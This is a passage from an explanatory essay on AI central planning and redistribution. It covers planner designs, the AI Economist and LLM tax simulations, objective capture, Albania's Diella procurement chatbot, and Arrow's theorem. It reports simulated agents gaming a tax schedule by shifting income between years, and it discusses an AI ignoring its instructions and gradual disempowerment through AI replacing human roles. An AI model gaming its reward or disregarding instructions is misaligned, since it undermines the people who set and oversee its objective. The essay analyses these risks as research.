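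Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why some decisions would stay local. Machine learning does worse in rare situations with little data. Radio signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover there must act alone. Laws may require human oversight, and many people will want a human judge whatever a machine can do. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to cover a shrinking share of the economy. As early evidence, they cite the cookie chain Mrs. Fields, which in the 1980s used a computer system to decide when its shops should mix dough and hand out free samples. They also note that US retailers with fewer than 100 employees took over half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. That fits the model, but large chains also have other advantages, such as bargaining power with suppliers.

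A chain is also a poor guide to a whole economy. It buys flour and rents shops at prices set by other people's bids, and it can compare its results with its competitors'. An AI that planned everything would have no outside prices to use, which was Mises's original point.

Another reply to the model is that markets create knowledge as well as transmit it. *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* quotes a 2015 text by Kiesling, which describes realised profits as feedback that spurs people to discover new products and business models. Before somebody opens a vegan bakery in a small town, no database records whether it would survive. An AI could forecast the answer from similar towns or open a trial bakery, so a central planner could make such discoveries too. It is unclear whether one planner would try as many unpromising ideas as thousands of people risking their own money. *Testing Centralized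 and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares planning by one centre with planning by several, but its experiment doesn't yet include anything for the planners to discover.

The model also ranks arrangements by total surplus, which is how a utilitarian would rank them if an extra euro benefited everyone equally. Managers who have handed over their knowledge and their ovens have nothing to fall back on if negotiations fail. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people to lose bargaining power in this way and to have less reason to invest in their own skills. So an AI that makes central planning more productive could also make pre-tax incomes more unequal, and a fair outcome would then depend more on redistribution.

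### Three designs for an AI planner

Parson's thought experiment assumes the computing problem is solved. The imaginary AI, Max, can optimise any well-specified objective for billions of people and products. Goods are still scarce, some people still work, and firms still exist. Consumers choose what to buy, partly because Parson values that freedom and partly because Max needs their choices as data about what they want.

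Max could tell each firm which inputs it will receive and how much it must produce, as Soviet planners did. Parson calls this version Quantity Max and rejects it, even though all the quantities would match perfectly. Managers know things about their firms that Max doesn't, and they have their own interests. A manager with a quota of 10,000 chairs could use thinner wood, sell the leftover wood and overwork the staff. Max could issue more detailed orders, but managers could still abuse any discretion they had left, and there is little reason to have managers with no discretion. Parson also considers the loss of liberty unacceptable.

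Price Max sets prices and lets firms decide what to make. A manager who finds a way to use less wood now raises the firm's profit, so private and public interests are closer. But Max has to calculate every price, which requires data on resources, technologies and preferences across the whole economy. Parson thinks much of this data now exists, especially inside large companies, though tacit skills remain hard to record and firms have reasons to misreport. Even if Max succeeded, most of its prices would be close to those a competitive market produces.

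Parson therefore prefers a design in which buyers and sellers agree on a price and Max then adds a tax or subsidy. Economists call a tax or subsidy Pigovian, after Arthur Pigou, when it corrects for a transaction's effects on other people. Suppose a tonne of fertiliser sells for €300 and the run-off does €80 of damage to a river. Pigovian Max adds an €80 tax, which raises the price to €380. A farmer who would gain €350 from the fertiliser no longer buys it, while one who would gain €500 still does. Most of the information comes from the market, people remain free to trade, and Max corrects for pollution and takes away monopoly profits.

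This design is the most plausible of the three, although market prices wouldn't give Max all the information it needs. Two firms that expect a subsidy might agree on a false price, and a monopolist's price includes the monopoly profit, so Max would have to recalculate some prices itself. It would also need to value the damage to the river, which nobody buys or sells. Governments now use surveys and indirect evidence for this, and Parson calls their methods quite crude.

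### What a planner needs before it can redistribute

Correcting prices for pollution doesn't make a society more equal. A tax on heating fuel may take a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's, even if the tax exactly matches the damage from pollution. Max could reduce inequality by charging poor buyers less and paying poor sellers more, but it needs a social welfare function to do that.

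Suppose a seller would accept €60 for a coat and a buyer would pay up to €100. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the €40 difference is the surplus from the trade. Max could always split the surplus equally by setting the price at €80, without knowing anything else about the two people. If it charges a poor buyer €65 instead, the buyer gains €35 and the seller €5. To justify that price, Max must decide how much the buyer's extra €15 matters compared with the seller's lost €15. This is fairly easy if the seller is a rich retailer but much harder if the seller is a struggling shopkeeper. A planner that redistributes has to make this comparison, but nobody in a market has to, because nobody there has to state what the overall distribution is for.

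Parson suggests that four parameters might come close to specifying the function:

- **Aversion to inequality** determines how much more a benefit counts when it goes to someone worse off, like ε in the Atkinson formula.
- **The discount rate** determines how much future outcomes count. At 3% a year, a benefit of 100 in fifty years counts as 23 today, and at 1% it counts as 61.
- **Aversion to risk** determines how much weight bad possible outcomes get compared with good ones.
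- **The weight on non-economic goods**, such as a clean environment, determines how much consumption the society gives up for them.

A legislature could debate four numbers, which is an advantage over a model that only its engineers understand. But the list leaves out a lot, including the measure of each person's welfare that Max needs. People's purchases are unreliable evidence of their welfare because people sometimes buy things that harm them. Parson imagines a personal AI assistant that would learn what someone values on reflection and pass on only what Max needs. Parson also assumes that a liberal state must add up individual welfare in some form. Rawls and Nozick, both liberals, rejected that, and no setting of the four parameters would give basic liberties the priority they have in Rawls's theory. Parson thinks the biggest risk is capture, in which a narrow group changes the objective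 to benefit itself.

Parson is too optimistic in concluding that Max could use individual prices to raise revenue without discouraging any trade. That may be true for a single coat, because if Max correctly predicts that the buyer would pay €100, it can take €10 of the surplus as tax and the sale still goes ahead. But if Max sets prices by income, people have less reason to earn. Someone who pays €400 more for the same goods when their income rises by €1,000 faces the same incentive as under a 40% income tax. A planner that redistributes therefore has to predict how much less people will work, no matter how well it can compute prices.

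### The AI Economist

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, built a simulated economy to study this trade-off. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Simulated workers learn how to earn income and spend effort under the current taxes, while a planner learns which taxes lead to the best result once the workers have adapted.

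In the main version, four simulated workers move around a grid of 25 by 25 squares. They gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses, earning 10 to 30 coins per house depending on their skill. A run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets in steps of five percentage points, which allows about 1.8 billion possible schedules. The simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner has data on incomes and trades but not on skill, so it can't tax skill directly.

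An agent's utility is

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) − L,

where C is the agent's coins, L is its accumulated labour and η (eta) is 0.23. An extra coin is worth about 1.7 times as much to an agent with 10 coins as to one with 100. Building a house costs 2.1 units of labour. For an agent that has 100 coins and the materials in hand, a payment of 10 coins adds about 3.4 to utility, so building is worthwhile. If the tax rate is 60% and a quarter of the tax comes back to the agent, the gain falls to about 1.9 and the agent does better to stop.

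Training the agents and the planner together is difficult because the agents' best behaviour depends on the taxes, and the best taxes depend on how the agents behave. Zheng and colleagues first let the agents learn without taxes, then exposed them to a wide range of nearly random rates before the planner began to optimise. Agents with little building skill learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled agent learned to buy materials and build, although nobody had programmed them to specialise.

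The planner had one of two objectives. Zheng and colleagues call the first "utilitarian", but it weights each agent's utility by the inverse of its income, so an agent with 10 coins counts ten times as much as one with 100. This is closer to the prioritarian view than to a plain sum. The other objective is equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is

1 − (N/(N − 1)) × Gini,

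where N is the number of agents. The adjustment makes equality exactly 0 when one agent has everything. Applied to the three policies for four people from the earlier comparison, with the figures now standing for coins, the objective gives these scores:

| Policy | Total | Equality | Equality times productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 100 | 160 | 0.42 | 67 |
| 25, 28, 32, 55 | 140 | 0.78 | 109 |
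| 24, 24, 24, 24 | 96 | 1 | 96 |

The planner would choose the policy that maximin and the sum of logarithms also favour. But its formula gives no weight to the richest person's coins, whatever the number of people, as long as that person remains the richest. For four people, the score is a weighted sum of their coins, with weights of 2 for the poorest, 4/3 for the next, 2/3 for the third and 0 for the richest. Cutting the richest person's coins from 55 to 32 and throwing the difference away would leave the score at 109. A planner with this objective could therefore destroy some of that person's wealth without lowering its score, which few egalitarians would accept.

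Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a free market, a version of the US federal income tax, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The Saez formula sets the marginal rate, the tax on the next coin earned, at

(1 − G)/(1 − G + a × e).

G is the weight society puts on money in the hands of people above a given income. The value of a rises with the number of people who earn about that income relative to the number who earn more. The elasticity e measures how strongly people's incomes respond when they keep more of each extra coin. If G is 0.2 and a is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 31%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 12%. In the experiment, a standard statistical estimate of the elasticity was 0.87, but the Saez tax produced the most welfare when the researchers assumed about 3.

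Much of this mismatch arose because agents affect one another. When the planner raised the rate on high incomes, the best builder bought less wood and stone. The prices of both fell, so the poorest agents earned less even though the higher rate didn't apply to them. The Saez formula misses this effect because it assumes that each person responds independently. In a simpler simulation where that assumption held, the AI planner and the formula produced nearly the same taxes.

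With four agents in the full simulation, the AI planner beat the best version of the Saez tax by 8% on the weighted utilitarian objective and by 12% on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The planner set its highest rates on middle incomes of 39 to 160 coins, with low rates just below and above that range. Zheng and colleagues say they can't offer an intuitive explanation of the tax schedules, which would be a problem for a government that had to defend such a schedule to taxpayers.

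The agents also learned to game this kind of schedule. Suppose the rate is 10% up to 40 coins, 60% from 40 to 160 and 10% above that. An agent that earns 150 coins in each of two years pays 140 in total. If it earns 300 in one year and nothing in the next, it pays 90. The high-income agents in the experiment shifted their work between years in roughly this way. They didn't do so under the US schedule, where rates rise with income and concentrating income in one year doesn't lower the tax. The AI planner still achieved the higher score, but the score doesn't measure how unequally such a schedule would treat people in a real economy. A consultant could lower their tax by delaying an invoice, which a nurse on a monthly salary couldn't do.

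Real people have tried an earlier version of the system. In a paper with the same main title, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) reported that its taxes improved equality times productivity by 16% over the Saez tax with simulated agents. They then recruited people online to play a version of the game for money and applied the AI's taxes without retraining. With these participants, the advantage on that measure largely disappeared, though the AI's taxes still scored higher than the Saez tax on welfare weighted by inverse income.

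### Language models as planners and citizens

Later researchers replaced the reward-trained agents with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, simulated up to 100 workers and gave each a short biography and a skill level based on US census data. Each worker chose how many hours to work, and a planner, also a language model, adjusted the tax brackets after every simulated year. The abstract reports gains over Saez, but in the paper's main comparison the planner raised social welfare by 93% over US tax rates, while a tuned Saez schedule raised it by 114%. The comparison favoured Saez because the researchers began their search for that schedule from the one the planner had found. They also used a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

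The 93% is also hard to interpret because workers in this comparison lose utility when they are dissatisfied with their taxes. The researchers set the penalty so that one badly chosen bracket halves a worker's utility. A schedule that satisfied everyone could therefore double measured welfare without changing anyone's income or hours. The workers' biographies partly determine which taxes satisfy them. One describes an entrepreneur to whom "higher taxes feel like a punishment for success", so the finding that entrepreneurs are sensitive to tax mostly reflects what the researchers put in.

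Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or fell depending on how well the winner set taxes. This shows that majority rule can leave a minority worse off even when the planner is supposed to maximise everyone's welfare, but it provides little evidence of how often real voters would do this.

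In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to set taxes for 50 simulated households over 120 months. The model's taxes had no clear advantage over the Saez tax or the US tax for the first 40 months, but then scored higher than both on equality multiplied by productivity. Inflation settled at about 8% under the model's taxes, and the Saez tax controlled it better.

*TaxAgent* and *The AI Economist* report opposite results for the productivity of a free market. In the *AI Economist* simulation by Zheng and colleagues, the free market always had the highest productivity, because taxes discouraged work. In the *TaxAgent* simulation by Wang and colleagues, it had the lowest, with unemployment above 10%. The results differ partly because *TaxAgent* defines productivity as average wealth, but the simulated economies also work differently. In Zheng and colleagues' grid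 world, demand for houses never runs out, whereas households in *TaxAgent* can spend too little to keep everyone employed. Planners trained in the two economies would therefore learn different lessons about redistribution, and neither simulation can establish which would apply to France or Brazil.

Simulated citizens are still useful for finding faults in a policy. If agents discover that they can cut their taxes by bunching income, the loophole exists for anyone with the same freedom, whether or not the agents resemble people. Simulations can also reveal side effects that a formula leaves out, such as the fall in the price of wood. They are much weaker evidence about the size of an effect, such as how many nurses would cut their hours if a tax rose by five percentage points. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that these methods depend on accurate simulators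 and can settle on an inferior policy without any sign that something has gone wrong.

When a language model represents a citizen, its answers may reflect the model more than the citizen. *PoliticalSim* (2026), a political simulation, measures how many simulated voters switch after news of an opinion poll, separately for each language model. Large differences between models would be a reason to distrust all of them, since they are meant to represent the same real electorate.

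Researchers can test simulated households against a reform that has already happened. *S²-MAS* (2026) does this with China's tax change of October 2018, which raised the monthly allowance from 3,500 to 5,000 yuan and revised the tax brackets. The study simulated the spending and savings of 1,060 urban households from September to December, with and without the reform. The researchers had not established that the data used to develop their models excluded these households, so a good match might partly reflect memorization. A government could avoid this problem by testing on new data, but only for reforms that some country has already tried. An AI searching through billions of tax schedules would mostly consider untried ones.

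## How the outcome depends on who sets the objective

Even a planner with a perfect simulator would need someone to tell it whose welfare counts. A model with three people and one tax rate is enough to show how much the outcome depends on that choice.

### One tax planner, four objectives

Suppose a person with skill w earns w for every hour of work. Working l hours takes l²/2 in effort, so each hour is harder than the one before. The state taxes all earnings at rate t and divides the revenue equally among everyone. A person then keeps (1 − t)w from each hour and stops working when the effort of another hour would exceed that amount, which happens at l = (1 − t)w. Their earnings before tax are (1 − t)w².

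With no tax they would earn w². Call this amount a, and its average over the whole society m. A person's welfare is their income after tax plus their share of the revenue, minus the cost of effort:

U = (1 − t)²a/2 + t(1 − t)m.

The first term is what they get out of their own work and the second is their share of the revenue. The tax rate that makes U as large as possible is

t = (m − a)/(2m − a),

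or zero if a is greater than m.

Suppose three people would earn 0, 72 and 360 without tax, so m is 144. The first is too ill to work. An AI could try every tax rate and keep the one with the highest score, changing only the objective between runs.

| Objective | Tax rate | Welfare of the three citizens | Their total | Gini coefficient of their final incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of welfare | 0 | 0, 36, 180 | 216 | 0.56 |
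| Welfare of the median voter | 1/3 | 32, 48, 112 | 192 | 0.37 |
| Welfare of the person who cannot earn | 1/2 | 36, 45, 81 | 162 | 0.28 |
| Revenue for a ruler who keeps it | 1/2 | 0, 9, 45 | 54 | 0.56 |

Under majority rule the middle person decides. Any proposal to raise or lower the rate from one third loses by two votes to one. The rate is one third in every society where the median voter's a is half the average.

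The utilitarian planner sets no tax because an extra coin is worth the same to everyone in this model. Moving coins between people adds nothing to total utility, and the tax discourages work. A utilitarian who thought that an extra coin benefits poor people more than rich people would choose a higher rate.

The last two objectives lead to the same tax rate but very different societies. The ruler collects 108 and leaves the person who can't work with nothing. The Gini coefficient among the citizens is the same as with no tax, since everybody loses the same proportion of their income. Someone who knew only the tax rate therefore couldn't tell whether the planner served the poorest citizen or the ruler. Even the rate and a promise to share the revenue wouldn't be enough to identify the planner's objective. A planner that gave the poorest person 80% of the weight, the richest 20% and the middle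 person none would also choose a rate of one third. Because U is linear in a, maximizing any weighted sum of welfare leads to the rate that suits a person whose a is the weighted average, which here is 0.2 × 360 = 72.

Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard analysed a more general version of this problem in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981). In their model too, people choose how much to work. A vote sets a single tax rate, and everyone shares the revenue equally. Redistribution depends on how far the decisive voter's income falls below the average. If a country extends the vote to poorer people, the decisive voter becomes poorer and taxes go up. If only the richest of the three people above could vote, the rate would be zero. The same logic would apply to an AI planner, with whoever wrote the objective taking the place of the decisive voter.

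### Kasy's argument about control of AI

*The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy, 2026) bases a general argument about AI on conflicts of this kind. The argument has three premises.

Kasy starts from a textbook definition of AI as the construction of systems that maximise a measurable objective. The tax planner fits this definition exactly. Governments also make heavy use of hand-coded rules for benefits, which don't maximise anything. But somebody chose those rules, so the argument mostly still holds if "rule" replaces "objective".

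The next premise is that people's interests conflict, so automated decisions create winners and losers. One of Kasy's examples is software that screens out job applicants who seem likely to join a union. If its predictions improve, the employer gains and those applicants do worse. Another example is a program that scores how likely defendants are to offend. Kasy thinks the real controversy is over jailing people for crimes they have not committed, rather than over the program missing some future offenders. The premise is hard to deny where distribution is concerned, because every change of objective in the table makes at least one person worse off.

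Kasy argues that the people who control the inputs to AI choose its objective. These inputs are data, computing power, expertise and energy, which Kasy calls the means of prediction. Training a large model takes so much of these inputs that few organisations can compete. Under a formula Kasy cites from researchers at Google DeepMind, halving the part of a language model's error that comes from limited data takes about twelve times as much data. Halving the part that comes from the model's limited size takes nearly eight times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. OpenAI had raised $57.9 billion by early 2026, by the count Kasy uses, and spent much of it on computing.

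Owners also shape how a model behaves after it has learned from text. Companies train it further on people's ratings of its answers, and the instructions given to raters reflect the owner's values. Kasy's example is Grok, a chatbot controlled by Elon Musk, which began regularly posting far-right and antisemitic messages after a change to the system. A ministry that used a rented model to run its benefits office would also get some of the owner's values.

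This last premise is the weakest for today's governments. The South African officials who cut the income threshold for the distress grant to R350 needed the legal power to make regulations, not a data centre, and a court could order them to change the threshold. Control of inputs gives influence over an objective, but law and politics can take that influence away, at least while the state is stronger than its suppliers. Kasy's own remedy, giving a say to the people AI decisions affect, works only if politics can do this.

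### Would a more obedient AI be safer?

Kasy thinks AI applications are typically controversial because people disagree with the objective, not because the system failed to achieve it. Kasy regards it as a mistake to focus, as many researchers do, on an AI that doesn't follow its objective, or follows it in a way nobody wanted, as the main danger. Kasy also thinks that people who fear a hostile superintelligence and people who can't wait for a benevolent one share bad assumptions, for example that AI progress is inevitable and that intelligence has only one dimension.

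The tax model supports Kasy up to a point. If an AI that serves the poorest citizen mistakenly sets the tax rate at 60% instead of 50%, that citizen ends up with 34.6 instead of 36. If the ruler takes over the objective, the same citizen ends up with nothing, even though the AI has made no error. But a badly written objective can do more harm than the error in the tax rate. An AI instructed to minimise the Gini coefficient would push the rate towards 100%, at which point hardly anyone works and everyone has almost nothing, including the person who wrote the objective and had complete control.

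Even if most controversies are about objectives, an AI that ignores its instructions could still be the worse danger, just as brakes matter even though most disputes about cars concern parking and traffic. One can worry about such an AI without holding any of the assumptions that Kasy attacks. The South African grant had both problems. The R350 threshold was a contested objective, while counting a loan as income was a failure by almost anyone's standard, including that of a ministry that wanted to pay only people below the threshold.

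Reducing one of the two dangers can make the other worse. If engineers make an AI follow instructions faithfully, the position of the person who gives the instructions becomes more valuable. A ruler with human tax collectors has to worry that some will refuse an order, leak it or carry it out badly, and an obedient AI would reduce that worry. So progress on obedience makes Kasy's question more urgent. That doesn't make obedience a bad thing to work on, since a democratic government also needs an AI that follows its instructions.

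### The prize for capturing one objective

Parson raises the same issue about Max, an imaginary planner meant to take away monopoly profits. But setting Max's objective, Parson points out, offers a larger opportunity for unearned gains than all the markets Max regulates. Someone who could shift the objective even slightly might become richer than any technology founder, or remake society to suit their own beliefs. Max's apparent neutrality could hide what they had done.

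Small shifts are also hard to resist because the people with the power to reverse them may lose too little to bother finding out what happened. In the tax model, suppose that the rate is one third, as the median voter wants, and a lobbyist for the richest person gets the planner to use 30%. The richest person gains 6.4 and the poorest loses 1.8. The median voter, who could reverse the change, loses only 0.1, because a small move away from anyone's favourite rate does them little harm.

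Parson's proposal that politics should set only four broad numbers is a partial remedy, because nobody can write an exemption for a particular factory into a number for aversion to inequality. This is an advantage over existing tax codes, where many favours are narrow exemptions. But Parson concedes that many technical steps lie between those numbers and what Max does, and that interested parties would very much like to influence these steps quietly. For example, the fertiliser's run-off does €80 of damage per tonne, and an official who persuades the engineers to value the damage at €40 saves the industry €40 a tonne without changing any of the numbers the public debated.

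The objective could also expand. Parson thinks it might be a small step from taxing pollution to rewarding conformity, piety or obedience to the current authorities. A planner that sets a price adjustment on every purchase already has the means to do this, so it would need only a new term in its objective.

How a society acquires such a planner also affects who writes its objective. Parson thinks a government is very unlikely to adopt one wholesale unless a severe crisis weakens the opposition, and a crisis is a bad time to decide what the economy is for. Alternatively, a few companies could build planning systems that control a large part of the economy, and the state could then take over those systems. They would have been built for profit and might contain no measure of anybody's welfare.

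### Albania's AI minister

Albania has tried to use AI against capture. In January 2025 its government launched a chatbot called Diella to help people use its online services. On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement, the contracts that the state awards to companies. The plan at that time was for Diella to assess each bid independently and objectively, according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Rama promised public tenders that would be "100% incorruptible", according to Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026).

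Software can't take bribes, so using it to evaluate tenders has some appeal. But the people who write a tender can decide who wins before the evaluation begins. If they require a certificate that only one company holds, even an honest evaluator will give that company the contract every time. The people who configure the evaluator have even more influence over the result. In Albania, Tirana Times reported that the president's decree gave Prime Minister Edi Rama direct responsibility for the AI system Diella. AKSHI, the agency that developed Diella, manages the state's databases and IT systems.

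Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that in December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors moved against eight people, including AKSHI's director and deputy director, in an investigation of the agency. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises a later investigation of the case by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some of them in cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Courts have ordered the seizure of over €40 million in assets.

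These are allegations. By mid-August 2026, prosecutors had charged the two officials and two company owners but indicted nobody. The tenders in question did not include the development of Diella, so the case provides no evidence that anyone tampered with the AI. But a government trying to take corruptible people out of procurement gave the job of building their replacement to an agency whose leaders now face charges of corruption in procurement. The news agency EFE noted this irony in ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

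It is also unclear what Diella will be allowed to decide. In February 2026 Shehu described it as technically still a chatbot, and an IT expert she interviewed knew of no public evidence that it could make decisions on its own. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an Albanian government page from around September 2026, reported that the economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement in the autumn of the following year. In November, 24 ore's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* reported from Paris that Rama wanted procurement to run entirely on AI. The same month, the Media and Information Agency's summary of the government's new procurement system, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, stated that technology would support every step but people would still make the decisions.

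In his speech on that occasion, Rama described a less restricted role for Diella than the summary did. He said Diella would supervise the technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. Both descriptions can be true if officials merely sign what Diella proposes, much as the Dutch student-grant officials did with their computer's decisions.

Rama also said in his speech that direct negotiations with a company, without any prior announcement, fell from 31% of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the most recent full year. If that is right, Albania made this improvement through ordinary legal and administrative reform, without AI. An advertised tender can still be rigged, so the drop doesn't show how clean the contracts are.

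### Rulers and equality in the past

The best evidence about who sets the objective comes from human rulers, and it is messier than the tax model would suggest.

On Meltzer and Richard's account, democracy should make societies more equal because it moves the decision from a rich minority to someone near the middle. Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson tested this across many countries in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (2015). They found that democracy raised tax revenue as a share of national income, but found no robust effect on inequality. Their explanations include that rich people can capture a democracy through lobbying or control of parties, and that the middle class may spend the revenue on itself, for instance on universities that few poor children attend. Democracy can also open careers to people the old regime excluded, some of whom become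 rich. Inequality data from autocracies are also poor, so a modest effect could easily go unnoticed.

Autocrats sometimes redistribute a great deal. Michael Albertus found in *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015) that Latin American autocracies had redistributed more land than the region's democracies. The military officers who seized power in Peru in 1968, for example, broke up the country's large estates. Albertus argues that rulers do this when they want to destroy a rival landowning elite and no parliament or court can stop them. So concentrated power can produce more equal shares, but the people who benefit depend on the ruler keeping that motive.

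The Soviet-type economies are a closer comparison for an AI planner, since the state set most wages and prices. Incomes there were fairly equal. Anthony Atkinson and John Micklewright, in *Economic Transformation in Eastern Europe and the Distribution of Income* (1992), put the Gini coefficient of household income per person in the mid-1980s at about 0.20 in Czechoslovakia and 0.26 in the Soviet Union, compared with 0.30 in Britain. According to *From Soviets to Oligarchs* (2018), by Filip Novokmet, Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman, the top tenth of Russians received less than 25% of national income at the end of the Soviet period and more than 45% by 1996. Russia had the same factories and oilfields in both periods, but too much else changed in those years to attribute the whole increase to a change of rulers.

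Money was a poor measure of privilege in the Soviet Union. Mervyn Matthews's *Privilege in the Soviet Union* (1978) describes the closed shops, special clinics and state country houses available to senior officials. Two people on 300 roubles a month were not equally well off if one could buy meat without queuing and the other often couldn't buy it at all. Christian Morrisson (1984) tried to add such benefits to the income figures for several communist countries and found noticeably more inequality than in the official figures. An AI planner that scored itself on money incomes would have rated the Soviet Union highly and missed the closed shops. The Gini coefficient also doesn't measure whether citizens can vote the planners out, which Soviet citizens could not do.

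### When rulers no longer need workers

Past rulers, however selfish, needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. Citizens in the tax model keep some of their income only because their labour is useful to the ruler. The ruler stops at 50% because people would work less at a higher rate and revenue would fall.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could remove a government's financial reason to invest in its citizens. They compare this to the "resource curse", the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their citizens. A government funded by income tax has a reason to build schools and hospitals, because educated and healthy people earn more. A government funded by oil has less reason to, and one funded by AI might have almost none.

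Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* that doesn't depend on a greedy ruler. States and markets serve people partly because people vote and shop, but also because these institutions need human workers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles one by one, each institution can drift away from human interests without anyone intending it. For example, a state that replaces its police officers with machines might lose the check that officers can provide by refusing to fire on a crowd.

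Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) support the economic half of the argument in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. In their model, once AI can do every economically valuable task better than humans, labour's share of income shrinks and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. Ownership of capital is far more concentrated than the ability to work, since each person has only one brain. They cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for holdings of public stock. They conclude that only policies aimed at capital, such as giving everyone a stake in it or taxing it to fund a basic income, would reduce inequality for long.

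Suppose that in the three-person society, machines now produce 432, which is what the three citizens would have earned together without tax, and human labour is worth nothing. If the citizens control the tax, they can take all the machines' income without discouraging anyone's work, and each gets 144. (A real government would have to leave something for investment in new machines or pay for it itself.) If the ruler controls the tax, the citizens get nothing. Compared with the economy with workers, the citizens' total welfare rises from 192 to 432 under majority rule and falls from 54 to zero under the ruler.

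Voting alone doesn't help citizens if they can't tax the machines' income. If foreigners own the machines and 80% of the income flows abroad untaxed, each citizen's share is 28.8, which is less than the poorest citizen had when the median voter set the tax on work. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality within a country is the same whether foreigners or an autonomous AI take the income, so the owners Kasy worries about and disobedient machines would have the same effect on it.

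Democracies already support many people who don't work, including pensioners and people with severe disabilities. Pensioners can vote to protect this support, and workers have reason to back it because they expect to grow old. But these programmes developed in states that needed most of their adults, so they are weak evidence of how a state would treat people if it needed almost none of them.

Another reply is that sharing would become cheap. If AI made an economy a hundred times richer, a ruler could give every citizen their present income for about 1% of output, and might do so out of kindness or to avoid trouble. That seems plausible for many rulers, but citizens would then depend on a gift that the next ruler could withdraw.

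The historical analogy is disputed too. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) tracked countries over long periods, including the years before they had much oil, and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to harm democracy in the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, the harm came once rulers controlled the revenue, which fits the argument about AI fairly well.

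Evidence on wartime taxes also fits, but it can be explained in two ways. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, in *Taxing the Rich* (2016), found that countries raised top tax rates sharply when they fought wars with mass armies, and that extending the vote made much less difference. One explanation is that the rich share when they need soldiers. Scheve and Stasavage argue instead that many voters thought it was fair for the rich to contribute money because poor men were being conscripted. If beliefs about fairness caused the tax increases, citizens could keep some influence after their labour had lost its value, provided they still had a vote that counted.

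Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse, and Drago and Laine accept it as one. Norway had been a working democracy for decades before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, so its voters could insist that the revenue go to the public. If a country waited until AI produced most of its income before giving citizens a say, its ruler would have little to gain from agreeing to give them one.

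## Letting the governed choose the objective

Citizens who can set an AI's objective still need a way to turn millions of opinions into one formula. Voting is the obvious method, but a vote can fail to produce a consistent ranking of the options even when each voter's own ranking is consistent.

### Arrow's theorem

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara must tell an AI how to spend a budget surplus. Ana ranks schools first, then clinics, then pensions. Ben ranks clinics first, then pensions, then schools. Cara ranks pensions first, then schools, then clinics. Schools beat clinics, clinics beat pensions, and pensions beat schools, each by two votes to one. An AI programmed to adopt whatever a majority prefers to the current policy would keep changing the policy forever. If a chairperson instead holds one vote between two options and a second between the winner and the remaining option, the option held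 back until the end always wins, so the chairperson can decide the result by setting the order of the votes.

Cycles don't arise on every question. In the tax model with a single rate, everyone's welfare fell as the rate moved away from their favourite, so the median voter's rate beat all the others. But if three people vote on how to divide a fixed sum among themselves, some other division can always win a majority against the current one. Voting on a tax schedule with many brackets has much the same problem.

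Kenneth Arrow showed in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. Arrow considered rules that take everyone's ranking of three or more options and return one consistent ranking for society. No such rule meets all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
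- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail.

Majority voting fails because it doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. A points system does, but it breaks the condition about pairs of options, which economists call independence. Suppose three voters rank A first, then B, then C, while two voters rank B first, then C, then A. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, B wins with 7 points, while A gets 6 and C gets 2. If C drops out, A beats B by three votes to two. So whoever draws up the AI's list of options could change the winner by adding an option that nobody ranks first.

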